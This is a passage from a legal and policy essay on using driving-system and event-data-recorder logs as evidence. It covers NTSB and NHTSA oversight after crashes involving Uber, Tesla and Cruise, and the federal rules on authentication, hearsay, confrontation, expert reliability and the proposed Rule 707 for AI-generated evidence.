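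The ban can also hurt the company. In a civil trial over the Tempe crash, it would have kept Uber from showing the jury a federal finding that listed the operator's phone use first among the causes. The ban covers only civil suits for damages, so it would not have applied to the prosecution of Vasquez, though a judge could have excluded the report on other grounds.

### Tesla's removal from an investigation

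Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla became a party to the NTSB's investigation and agreed in writing not to release information from it without the agency's approval.

Within a week, Tesla published some of the log data. The company said that Huang had received several warnings earlier in the drive to hold the steering wheel, and that the car had not detected his hands on it in the six seconds before the crash. When the NTSB objected, Elon Musk tweeted that the agency was "an advisory body" and that Tesla would always release critical safety data immediately (Fortune, 2018).

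In its preliminary report in June, the NTSB reported that the last of those warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash, and that the car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds. Tesla's figures were accurate, but they made Huang look more careless than the complete record did. The car also inferred hand contact from the turning force on the wheel, so it could miss a lightly resting hand.

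Tesla issued another statement around April 10, this time blaming the crash on Huang's inattention. The next day, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt phoned Musk and told him that Tesla was no longer a party to the investigation. In a letter confirming the call, the NTSB (2018) described the statement as incomplete and speculative about the cause. Tesla announced that it had withdrawn voluntarily. In *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, Korosec (2018) described this as a move to preempt its removal.

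After Tesla lost party status, investigators could still subpoena its data. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* uses data from the car to establish that Autopilot was steering. The Board blamed both the system's limitations and the driver, who had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. Tesla remained involved in two other NTSB investigations, which suggests that the agency needed the company's help too much to exclude it entirely.

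Musk's point about releasing safety data quickly has some merit, because an NTSB investigation often takes more than a year and other owners may need a warning sooner. But Tesla's statements mostly defended the company, and the rules already allow a party to share information internally to fix a safety problem and to publish facts with the lead investigator's approval.

### The campaign for standard data

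The NTSB has asked for years for records that investigators could read with less help from the manufacturer. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Williston, Florida, it asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that vehicles with automated controls should record. It also asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles and to set a standard reporting format. According to an NTSB list of its recommendations, the data should be "readily available" to NTSB investigators and NHTSA regulators.

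NHTSA (2018) replied that voluntary compliance was the best approach until the industry agreed on standard data. In March 2026, the NTSB (2026) named the continued lack of a federal requirement as a safety issue in its report on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system.

The same investigation led to a more specific request. The NTSB now wants NHTSA to amend Part 563, the event data recorder standard, so that new cars capable of Level 2 driving must record:

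- whether the system was available
- whether it was engaged, or had refused to engage
- the alerts it gave the driver
- faults in the system and in related features such as automatic emergency braking

NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, lists this new request among the agency's open priorities. It no longer lists the three data requests from 2017, which this one has probably replaced. NTSB blames "inaction" by NHTSA and its parent department for data that remain inconsistent across manufacturers.

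With the requested data, investigators could use a commercial tool to find out whether the steering assistance was on, which is the main question about the crash with the parked truck. The data would be less helpful for a crash like the one in Tempe, because investigators would still need the driving-system log and the company's help to learn what the system detected and why it failed to brake. NHTSA does not have to accept NTSB recommendations.

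### NHTSA's crash-reporting order

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, requires manufacturers and operators of vehicles with Level 2 driver assistance or automated driving to report certain crashes. They submit a short report for each of these crashes rather than a copy of the log.

A June 2025 amendment relaxed the order. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one. For a Level 2 vehicle, these include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, deploy an airbag, or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car had to be towed. They report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly, and only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

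The longer deadline may improve the first reports, since a company can learn more from a log in five days than in one. Dropping the tow-away crashes loses some information, because a car can be badly damaged without an airbag deploying.

A bigger weakness is that a company can report only the crashes it knows about. The NTSB found that Ford had no way to learn of crashes like the two the NTSB investigated. It has asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of crashes automatically. Teslas already send crash data to the company, which partly explains why Tesla reports so many more Level 2 crashes than other manufacturers, so the totals are a poor guide to which system is safest.

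NHTSA also relies on the company to describe the crash honestly. The agency can demand more data or open an investigation, but it first has to suspect that something is missing.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

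Cruise had video of the whole event, and its staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. But the company told journalists about only the first part of the crash, and its early reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the taxi first stopped. Cruise insisted it had played the full video.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, largely accepted that Cruise had tried to play the full video to regulators. But it found that a poor internet connection had probably prevented some of them from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud, intending to let the video "speak for itself". The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators more than a plan to deceive them. That explanation is too charitable to Cruise's written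 reports, because a poor connection cannot explain why they omitted the dragging.

The California department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise agreed to settlements of $112,500 with the state's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million with NHTSA over its incomplete reports. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid trial if it met certain conditions.

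Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company losing hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. Losing its permits did the company far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days of the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

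## Proving that a log is genuine, and whether it is hearsay

NTSB investigators can use any record they trust without asking a judge. In a lawsuit over the crash with the parked truck, the manufacturer must show that its log is admissible under the rules of evidence before a jury can see it. The raw file may hold hundreds of thousands of coded entries, so the manufacturer also has to make the log readable, which an engineer can do by putting the entries in a spreadsheet.

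Suppose the manufacturer's engineer picks out the last ten seconds, converts the speeds to miles per hour, replaces the codes with words and adds a column of comments. Three of the rows look like this:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Turning force on the wheel (newton-metres) | Steering assistance | Engineer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 70 | 0.2 | On | |
| 4.2 | 70 | 2.9 | On | Driver grips the wheel |
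| 4.1 | 70 | 3.1 | Off: driver override | Driver takes control |

The speed and turning force are recorded measurements, "driver override" is a recorded inference, and the engineer wrote the comments. A judge may therefore admit some columns and exclude others.

### What counts as genuine

Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims it is. This is the lenient threshold from Rule 104(b).

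How much the manufacturer must prove depends on what it claims. It takes on a heavy burden if it presents the spreadsheet as a true account of who was steering. It can instead present the spreadsheet as a table that its engineer made from this car's log, and then it has to show only that the log came from the car and the table came from the log. A careful lawyer will make this smaller claim and leave the question of who was steering to expert testimony.

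Rule 901(b) lists ways to meet the threshold. The simplest is testimony from a witness with knowledge, under Rule 901(b)(1). The engineer can explain which file she opened, which rows she chose and how she converted them. If a technician copied the file from the wreck, the manufacturer needs his or her testimony too, because the engineer can't say where the file came from. The manufacturer can also point to distinctive features of the file under Rule 901(b)(4), such as speeds that match those in the event data recorder.

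Rule 901(b)(9) allows a party to describe a process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result". For the spreadsheet, the party would have to explain how the car writes each entry and how the decoding software reads it, then show that both work. Someone who knows only how to export the file could not do this.

### Certificates in place of witnesses

Since 2017, two federal rules have let a qualified person certify in writing facts such as the copying of a file, which avoids the expense of bringing a technician to court. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process generates. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, and the certifier normally identifies the data by comparing hashes. The party using a certificate must notify the other side beforehand and let it inspect the record.

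A Rule 902(14) certificate could show that the engineer worked from an exact copy of the car's memory, and a Rule 902(13) certificate could cover the log itself. Neither would cover her comments, because she wrote them herself.

Rule 902(13) also requires the process to produce an accurate result, and a certificate that omits this may fail. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the Texas Law Review, describes *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a federal case in Mississippi. The court refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that had collected the data.

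The essay also describes *United States v. Gogic* (2025), in which prosecutors in New York offered spreadsheets of messages from an encrypted platform, allegedly decrypted and organised using AI. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets as a group because the government's certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the federal evidence rules committee, observed that the judge had arguably confused reliability with genuineness. The complaint about origins, at least, does seem to concern genuineness. A certificate for the engineer's spreadsheet should therefore identify which field in the raw log each column came from.

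The other side can argue that the data are unreliable even if the certificate is complete, according to the official note to Rule 902(13), which Furman quotes.

### The argument over Rule 901(b)(9)

The Texas essay examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed Rule 901(b)(9). The courts found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible in 12 of them, and in the other seven they excluded it or held that the trial judge should have.

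Only two of the parties offering evidence had used Rule 901(b)(9). By the essay's totals, both succeeded, but so did 10 of the 17 who had relied on something else. Thirteen of the opinions mentioned a witness with knowledge as another way to authenticate evidence. Six concerned documents that a person had made from a device's data, including exhibits summarising a vehicle's GPS records, which are much like the engineer's spreadsheet.

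These numbers are a rough guide to what judges write about, but not to what happens in ordinary cases. The judicial opinions in the study came from searches of two commercial databases, and judges usually don't write an opinion about a log that nobody challenges.

The opinions are also hard to reconcile. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), the Eighth Circuit accepted evidence from an Apple AirTag through a witness who had used it to track missing mail but did not know how it worked. Her testimony was enough, although the written certificates for the UPS truck had not been. In *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States* (2021), a federal court in New York suggested that a party would need an expert report to authenticate an algorithm's output, but not the underlying data. Under that approach, a log entry reading "driver override" would need an expert's support, while the recorded speeds might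 be admitted without it.

Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9). He points out that the other examples in Rule 901(b) are ways to authenticate a particular item, such as a letter or a recording, whereas this one concerns a system that produces items. He argues that judges should not use the lenient standard for genuineness to decide whether a system works. Suppose a judge thinks the decoding software is only 40 percent likely to be accurate. Under Rule 901(b)(9), that doubt would not keep the spreadsheet out if a reasonable jury could find the software accurate.

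The rules committee conceded that the provision is "an odd fit" but declined to repeal it because it worried that repeal would make it harder to authenticate readings from simple machines, such as electric scales and blood-pressure monitors. The 19 opinions give little support for this worry, since nearly all involved phones, computers or other fairly complex devices. But disputes about scales may be too routine to produce written opinions.

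In some of the opinions, judges have used the provision's wording to demand proof of a system's accuracy when the only issue should have been genuineness. This is the opposite of the problem Imwinkelried fears, which is that the provision makes accuracy too easy to prove. If that proof requires an expert, the stricter rules on expert evidence also apply, and a test that was supposed to be easy becomes one of the hardest to meet.

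*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* favours keeping the provision for now, because without it a layperson might introduce device data with no check on its accuracy. That seems right for driving logs. The revised draft of Rule 707, the committee's proposed rule on AI evidence, would probably cover a "driver override" entry but not a plain speed reading.

### Two proposed changes

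The proposed amendment to Rule 104 would abolish "conditional relevance", the idea that some evidence is relevant only if another fact is true. The amendment has been open for public comment since August 14, 2026, according to U.S. Courts. In a note quoted in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* (Berman, 2026), the committee argues that almost all evidence fits this description, so there is no reason to treat it as a special category.

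A judge deciding whether evidence is relevant could also rely expressly on common knowledge. In the note's example, jurors in a farming state probably know that fertiliser containing ammonium nitrate can explode, but a party in a city may have to prove it. Few jurors would know what "mode 3" means in a raw driving log, so the manufacturer would still have to explain the code.

The amendment would probably not make it harder to prove that the spreadsheet is genuine. Its more-likely-than-not standard would apply only where the rules do not provide otherwise, and Rule 901(a) already sets a lower one.

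Furman reports that the committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. A party alleging that someone had fabricated an item with generative AI would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not genuine. The draft covers text as well as video, so it could apply to a log fabricated that way. But it would not apply if the engineer had typed false numbers into her spreadsheet herself, even though the harm would be the same.

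The committee has not proposed the draft for adoption, partly because deepfake challenges still seem rare. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had dealt with one.

### Why a machine's output is usually not hearsay

A genuine log can still face a hearsay objection. The hearsay rule exists mainly because jurors can't watch an absent speaker answer questions under cross-examination. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so most federal courts hold that output a machine produces by itself is not hearsay.

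In a leading case, park police stopped Dwonne Washington, who was driving about 30 mph in a 55 mph zone near Washington, D.C. A military laboratory found alcohol and the drug PCP in his blood. Three technicians ran the tests, but only the laboratory's director testified. Washington argued that the test printouts were hearsay statements by the technicians.

In *United States v. Washington* (2007), the Fourth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that data from a blood-testing machine was not hearsay, because the data came from the machine and only a person can make a hearsay statement. No technician had looked at the blood and concluded that it contained PCP, so a technician who testified could only have repeated what the machine had printed.

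Judge Michael, dissenting, would have attributed a computer's output to its operators unless the computer had produced it without any human help or input. A driving log might pass even that test, because nobody operates the logging system while the car is moving. The car measures how the driver turns the wheel and presses the pedals, but the driver is not asserting anything by those actions. In an archived manual, the U.S. Department of Justice similarly treats pressing "send" on an email as a command to a computer.

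In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the defendant said he was still in Mexico when Border Patrol agents arrested him near the border. One agent had recorded the coordinates on a GPS device, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a digital tack at those coordinates, on the US side. The Ninth Circuit held that the tack was not hearsay if the program had placed it automatically, but would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed and labelled it by hand.

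No witness had explained where the tack came from, so the judges typed the coordinates into Google Earth themselves and got an identical tack. Judges couldn't run the same check on a manufacturer's private software, so the manufacturer should have a witness who can say which parts of the log the car fills in and which parts a person can edit.

The defendant had objected only on hearsay grounds. The Ninth Circuit said that concerns about malfunction or tampering are authentication issues, which he had not raised. A driver's lawyer who doubts a log should probably object on both grounds.

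### What the engineer adds

Hearsay becomes a problem when a person types, interprets or summarises the data. In *United States v. Moon* (2008), published by FindLaw, the Seventh Circuit used the example of a doctor who orders a blood test. The laboratory's raw results are not statements, but the doctor's conclusion that the patient has diabetes is. If the manufacturer offers the engineer's spreadsheet to prove what happened, a judge could reasonably divide it like this:

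| Part of the spreadsheet | Where it came from | Is it hearsay? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and turning force | The car recorded them automatically | Probably not, if the unit conversion was automatic too |
| "Off: driver override" | The car recorded a code, and the engineer put it into words | The code probably isn't, but her translation may be |
| The selection of rows | The engineer chose them | Not in itself, but it could mislead by omission |
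| The comments | The engineer wrote them | Yes |

The line is not always this clear. Judge Michael's dissent cites *United States v. Salgado* (2001), in which the Sixth Circuit treated a computer's stored record of phone numbers as hearsay but admitted it under the business-records exception.

That exception covers records that a business makes at about the time of the events, from information supplied by someone with knowledge, as a regular part of its work. It could cover a repair shop's note that a mechanic replaced the car's steering sensor a week before the crash. A raw driving log doesn't normally need the exception, but lawyers often rely on it in case the judge takes a broader view of hearsay.

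The exception probably won't cover the engineer's comments if she made the spreadsheet for the lawsuit. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a statement that a train driver had given his railway after a crash. The railway regularly collected such statements, but they were useful mainly for litigation, not for running trains. The argument for admitting the engineer's comments would be stronger if she had made the same spreadsheet a week earlier to investigate a software fault, especially if she did this for every serious crash.

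The manufacturer can avoid most of this by calling the engineer as a witness. She can then testify to her opinions and answer questions about them, subject to the rules on expert testimony. If the log is too long for the jury to examine conveniently, Rule 1006 also allows a summary as evidence, as long as the other side can examine the original data. A judge would probably make her remove the comments first, because they are arguments for an interpretation of the data.

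The plaintiff has an easier position because a company employee's statement about a matter within her job is not hearsay when an opponent offers it against the company. If the engineer had written "system disengaged without warning", the plaintiff could use that comment against the manufacturer, but the manufacturer could not necessarily use "driver takes control" in its own favour.

### When prosecutors use a log

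If the state charges the driver with a crime, the Sixth Amendment right to confront witnesses also applies. Since *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally can't use an absent person's "testimonial" statement unless that person is unavailable and the defendant has had a chance to cross-examine them. *Human Confrontation* (Coleman, 2026) describes testimonial statements as, roughly, those that people mean or understand to be trial evidence.

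The raw log would probably be admissible under the right to confront witnesses, because lower courts have generally held that the right does not apply to data from a machine. The Seventh Circuit asked in *Moon*, "How could one cross-examine a gas chromatograph?" The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a laboratory analyst's report can be testimonial, but the Fourth Circuit still followed *Washington* in *United States v. Otis Drayton Jr* (2015). The Supreme Court has hinted that it might treat a bare printout differently from a report, but it has not settled the question.

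A spreadsheet that an engineer made for prosecutors is much more likely to be testimonial. If she has left the company, prosecutors may want to call a colleague who has read her work instead. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) considered a similar substitution in *Smith v. Arizona*. An analyst named Rast had tested suspected drugs, but the state called another analyst, Longoni, who based his opinion on her records.

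Arizona argued that Rast's statements only explained the basis of Longoni's opinion. The justices rejected this because his opinion had no support unless her statements were true. They sent the case back without deciding whether the statements were testimonial. Lower courts now disagree about whether an expert may rely on an absent analyst's testimonial report without describing it to the jury. According to Furman, most seem to think the expert may not.

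The safest course is for the colleague to ignore the spreadsheet and make a new one from the raw log. This is easier with a log than with a drug sample, because reading a log does not use it up. The colleague would still need a way to decode the file independently. If the only available explanation of "mode 3" is in the absent engineer's notes, the colleague would again be relying on the absent engineer's statements.

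*Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) also limits the use of certificates in criminal cases. The Supreme Court accepted that an official who does not testify could certify a copy of an existing record, but could not create a new record as evidence against a defendant. A certificate that two hashes match is therefore probably acceptable without testimony, but a certificate that the log shows the driver taking over probably is not.

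### Machines that mislead

Courts that reject hearsay objections say that accuracy is a question for authentication, but the rules committee says that authentication is the wrong place for it. If nobody offers expert testimony, it may be unclear who is supposed to check the machine's accuracy.

In *Machine Testimony*, Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth argues that a machine can mislead a jury even though it is not a person making a hearsay statement. Human witnesses can lie, speak ambiguously, forget or misperceive, while machines have "black box dangers" that can make their output false by design, unclear or analytically wrong.

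The entry "driver override" could have all of these problems. The manufacturer might have set the threshold so low that the weight of a resting hand triggers it. The word "override" might also cover pressing the accelerator. A worn sensor could record a force that nobody applied. Cross-examining the engineer would help only if she knew about these possibilities. Roth warns that an expert who merely repeats a machine's output can make it seem that the machine has been scrutinized when it hasn't.

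Her proposed safeguards start before any crash, with software testing and design rules that consider competing points of view. Before trial, each side could run the program with different inputs, examine its earlier outputs and, if necessary, read its source code. For the disputed spreadsheet, the driver's expert might replay the log with a weaker turning force to see when "override" appears. At trial, a party could challenge the machine's output much as it would a witness, and the judge could give the jury special instructions or require supporting evidence.

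Roth does not want a general ban on risky machine evidence. The hearsay rule depends on oaths and cross-examination, which do not suit machines. It also excludes a lot of useful evidence and has many exceptions with little empirical basis. Courts turned to machines partly because human witnesses are so fallible, and a ban could push them back towards relying on the driver's account of who was steering. Roth's later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, extends her criticism to other sources that lawyers can't usefully cross-examine, including animals and absent people.

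Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, according to a summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He is concerned about non-expert witnesses, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. He argues that the existing hearsay exceptions would let judges admit the better AI evidence. This would be simpler than writing new safeguards, but judges would have to decide whether a log entry such as "driver override" is a statement by AI or ordinary software output. Exceptions written for people would also do little to show whether a sensor threshold was too low.

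Roth's approach is hard to carry out because access to driving software is expensive and manufacturers will resist it to protect trade secrets. Capra responds to calls for broader checks by arguing that the federal rules screen evidence for reliability only in categories that raise special concerns, and leave the rest to the jury. That is a fair reason not to demand source code for every speed reading, but a weak reason to leave a contested inference untested when the manufacturer designed the software and benefits from the answer.

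Other scholars disagree about what confrontation should require in criminal cases. Sites (2014), in *Rise of the Machines*, favours a test based on how much control the operator has over the machine. Under that test, defendants would have no right to question the operators of many modern machines, which he finds troubling. Roth would treat some machines as witnesses for constitutional purposes and give defendants a meaningful chance to challenge their output, though not necessarily through live testimony.

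Coleman argues that this is not enough, because a defendant's dignity requires a human accuser who will face them in court, however reliable the machine is. Prosecutors would have to produce a "proximate witness", chosen for involvement with the system, knowledge of it, ability to represent it and responsibility for it. The engineer who made the spreadsheet might know the log format well but not have helped design the override detector. Calling her might satisfy the driver's interest in facing an accuser, but the driver's lawyer would probably learn more about that entry by testing the software.

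## Whether the log is reliable enough to admit

Suppose the judge in the parked-truck case accepts that the spreadsheet came from the car's log and that its speed and steering columns are not hearsay. The manufacturer wants its engineer to tell the jury that the driver took control 4.1 seconds before impact. That is an expert opinion, so the judge has to decide whether her method is reliable enough for the jury to hear her opinion. Courts have a lot of experience with this question for speeds from event data recorders (EDRs), but much less for entries that record the driving software's inferences about the road or the driver.

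### Frye and Daubert

The older test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to admit an early lie-detector test. The court required a technique to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Under *Frye*, the judge only has to determine whether specialists in the field think a technique is sound.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced *Frye* in the federal courts and told judges to examine the method themselves. They usually ask whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it produces errors, and what standards control its use. General acceptance still counts, but it is no longer the only test. Most states now follow some form of *Daubert*, though a few, such as Pennsylvania, have kept *Frye*.

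Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's opinion to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. The judge must find it more likely than not that the opinion meets each requirement.

The testimony of the manufacturer's engineer could fail any of the last three requirements. Ten seconds of log data may be too little if an earlier warning explains what the driver did. Her decoding software may be untested. Or the software may be sound, but she may have run a version written for a later model.

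### How recorder data passed

In *Matos v. State* (2005), a Florida appeals court applied the Frye test to data that prosecutors had offered from a car's EDR. The court held that recording and downloading the data was "not a novel technique or method" and that the relevant specialists generally accepted it. Courts in Illinois, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Maryland also accepted such data between 2002 and 2015.

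Some of the reasoning in these cases has little to do with accuracy. The Illinois court, for example, observed that the microprocessors in crash sensors also run computers and televisions. That is true, but it doesn't show that a speed reading is accurate when the wheels are skidding.

A Delaware court examined the evidence more closely in *State of Delaware v. Kwarease A. Byard* (Johnston, 2018). Byard was charged with assault, reckless driving and speeding after a one-car crash, and prosecutors wanted a state police corporal to testify to the speed recorded by the car's EDR. Byard asked the court to exclude the testimony unless the state proved that such data were reliable. No Delaware court had ruled on the question, so the court went through the Daubert factors one at a time.

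The state called Richard Ruth, an engineer who had spent 33 years at Ford and now ran a consultancy that reads EDRs. He testified that researchers had compared recorded speeds with independent measurements, such as GPS, and published the results in peer-reviewed journals. The recorders were generally accurate to within 4 percent for speed and 10 percent for the change in speed during a crash. He cited the federal accuracy standard and said he knew of nobody in crash reconstruction who rejected the data. The judge refused to exclude the evidence but left for later the question of whether the corporal was qualified to explain it.

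The ruling is probably right, but some of its support is weaker than it looks. The 4 percent figure describes recorders in general, and tests under hard braking have produced errors several times larger. The federal standard also does not require readings to match the car's true speed.

The judge also relied on other courts' decisions to find general acceptance, calling them "an overwhelming chorus of approval". Courts citing one another does not establish that engineers agree, and the opinion identifies only one earlier appellate decision with a full Daubert analysis. In that case, *State v. Clary*, an unpublished Arizona decision from 2016, the court had itself relied on Frye cases.

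The courts in *Clary* and *Byard* both found the data reliable enough to admit, but the error rates in the two cases differ. In *Clary*, the expert gave them as about 4 mph for speed and 10 mph for the change in speed. In *Byard*, they were 4 and 10 percent. Somebody may have confused the units. For a recorded change in speed of 20 mph, the error would be 10 mph using the *Clary* figure but only 2 mph using the *Byard* figure.

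By May 2018, Johnston had found no court that had rejected EDR evidence when a party challenged its reliability. The Supreme Court of Georgia excluded a speed reading the next year in *Mobley*, but it did so because police had downloaded the reading without a warrant.

A judge who finds the recorder reliable can still limit what an expert says about it. For example, the judge could let an expert testify that the brake was off at each half-second reading, but not that the driver never touched it. Limiting testimony this way seems a better use of Rule 702 than another general argument about whether EDRs work.

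### From a speed to a label

The evidence that satisfied the court in *Byard* would be much harder to assemble for a driving-system log. Suppose a log says that the software detected a pedestrian, and one side wants to prove from this that a pedestrian was there:

| What the judge asks | Speed reading, as in *Byard* | "Pedestrian" label |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested it? | Yes, against GPS and other instruments | The manufacturer probably has, by comparing labels with footage that people have checked |
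| Have others reviewed the tests? | Yes, in engineering journals | Often not, if the results are private |
| What is the error rate? | About 4 percent in general | It depends on light, distance, weather and software version |
| What standards apply? | Part 563, the federal EDR standard | Part 563 does not cover it |
| Do specialists accept it? | Police, insurers and investigators use it | Few people outside the company may know enough to say |

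The Frye test is hard to apply here for the same reason. Cameras and computers are not novel, so a court could admit the label as easily as the court in *Matos* admitted a speed. It could instead treat the particular classifier as the technique, and then the only specialists who understand it may work for the manufacturer.

Because autonomous vehicle software is updated, a study of last year's version may provide little evidence about the version the car was running when it crashed. This problem rarely arises in EDR cases.

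A single accuracy figure can also mislead. A classifier might correctly label 95 percent of pedestrians but also label 1 percent of other objects as pedestrians. On a city street where 1 object in 10 is a pedestrian, about 91 percent of its "pedestrian" labels will be right. On a rural highway where 1 object in 1,000 is a pedestrian, only about 9 percent will be right, because there are far more signs, posts and shadows to mislabel for each pedestrian. An expert who tells the judge only that the system is "95 percent accurate" has not said how likely a "pedestrian" label is to be right on the road in question.

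### Two uses of one entry

The classifier's accuracy matters little if a party offers the label only to show what the software computed. A log can be a reliable record of the classifier's labels even if the classifier is very bad at recognising pedestrians. The party does have to prove that the car saved the software's output accurately and that the output was decoded correctly. One way is to run the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software again and check whether the same labels appear.

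If the party offers the same label as evidence of what was in the road, it has to show both that the log is faithful and that the classifier is accurate in conditions like those of the crash.

The labels in the Tempe log helped explain why Uber's car didn't brake sooner, but they were wrong about what Elaine Herzberg was doing.

In the parked-truck case, the driver might offer an entry reading "stationary vehicle ahead" to show that the car had detected the truck and failed to warn him. Nobody disputes that the truck was there, so he doesn't need to prove that the car is generally good at detecting trucks. The *Benavides* plaintiffs used Tesla's data in much the same way.

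If the log is reliable, a manufacturer can use a "driver override" entry to show that the software switched off the steering assistance and what reason it recorded. To show that the driver meant to take control, the manufacturer needs evidence that the detector can tell a deliberate turn from a startled jerk. The company's own tests may not provide this evidence. Its engineers probably checked that the system disengages when a driver pulls on the wheel, as safety requires, but they may never have checked how often it disengages when the driver didn't intend it to.

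A judge can admit the entry for the first purpose and tell the jury not to use it for the second. Jurors may find that instruction hard to follow. If they read "driver override" on a screen, they will be inclined to believe that the driver overrode the system, so a neutral description such as "assistance off, code 3" might be fairer.

### The gap that Rule 707 would fill

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so if the manufacturer calls its engineer, the judge can examine her method. But the manufacturer might instead offer the log with a written certificate, or through a technician who downloaded the file and does not know how the software recognises objects. Furman concedes that Rule 702 does not clearly apply in either case.

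Because of this gap, a computer entry that means "the driver took over" might reach the jury after passing only the lenient test for genuineness, even though a human expert who said the same thing would have to show that the opinion was reliable.

The federal evidence rules committee drafted Rule 707 to close the gap. It released the first version for public comment in August 2025, and National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) sets out the main part of that version. The committee held two hearings. It also received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026), and then revised the rule in May 2026.

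| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | A product of artificial intelligence |
| What it leaves out | The output of simple scientific instruments | Facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof |
| Must an expert explain the system? | No, if other proof meets the Rule 702 requirements | Ordinarily yes, except in "exceptional circumstances" |
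| Notice to the other side | Not in the rule | Required |

Both versions impose Rule 702's requirements only when a party offers the evidence without an expert witness and Rule 702 would have applied if a witness had said the same thing.

Under the first version, lawyers would have argued about whether an EDR is a simple scientific instrument, as a thermometer plainly is. An EDR probably isn't, because it takes readings from several computers and stores them in a format that needs special software. Courts have nonetheless accepted EDRs for two decades. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad.

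### Testing the new definition

The May draft takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 federal law. The definition covers a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". It fits some kinds of crash evidence better than others.

A speed reading should usually fall outside the definition, because the car calculates it by counting wheel rotations and multiplying by the distance the tyre covers in each one, rather than predicting it. It is less clear whether the definition applies when the wheels are slipping and the car estimates its speed from several sensors. Read literally, the definition covers even an ordinary airbag controller, which decides whether to fire an airbag and influences a real environment by firing it. Under the draft note, judges would consider a longer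 passage in the same law, about systems that build models from what they perceive, which would help to exclude simple controllers.

A "pedestrian" label easily fits the definition, because the software perceives the road, classifies what it finds and uses the result to decide how to drive. But the rule also requires that Rule 702 would apply if a witness said the same thing, and that is harder to determine. A bystander can testify "I saw a pedestrian" without being an expert, but a witness who identified the pedestrian from a cloud of laser reflections would need expertise. The second comparison is closer to what the car does, so judges should probably apply the rule, although its text doesn't specify which comparison to make.

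The draft also doesn't distinguish between the two uses. If Herzberg's family had offered the Tempe labels to show how badly the software performed, it would have been absurd to make them prove that its methods were reliable. A judge could avoid this by treating the labels as ordinary facts about what a computer did, which a witness could report without giving an expert opinion, but a sentence in the note would be safer.

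Whether the rule covers a reconstruction video depends on what the AI did. An article on Mondaq gives a video reconstruction made entirely by AI as an example of the evidence courts may soon face. If the AI worked out where each car was and how fast it was moving, the video contains predictions, and the rule should cover them. If an engineer worked those out and the AI only drew the pictures, the predictions are the engineer's and the drawing program hardly fits the definition, though it could still add a detail that nobody calculated, such as brake lights. The rule would cover part of Tesla's augmented video, because the detected objects and planned path drawn over the camera footage are predictions, but the footage itself is not.

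Andrea Roth's suggested wording, "computer-generated conclusions", would classify the entries in a driving log better than either draft, because whether it covers an entry depends on the entry itself rather than on the kind of system that made it.

### What a judge would examine

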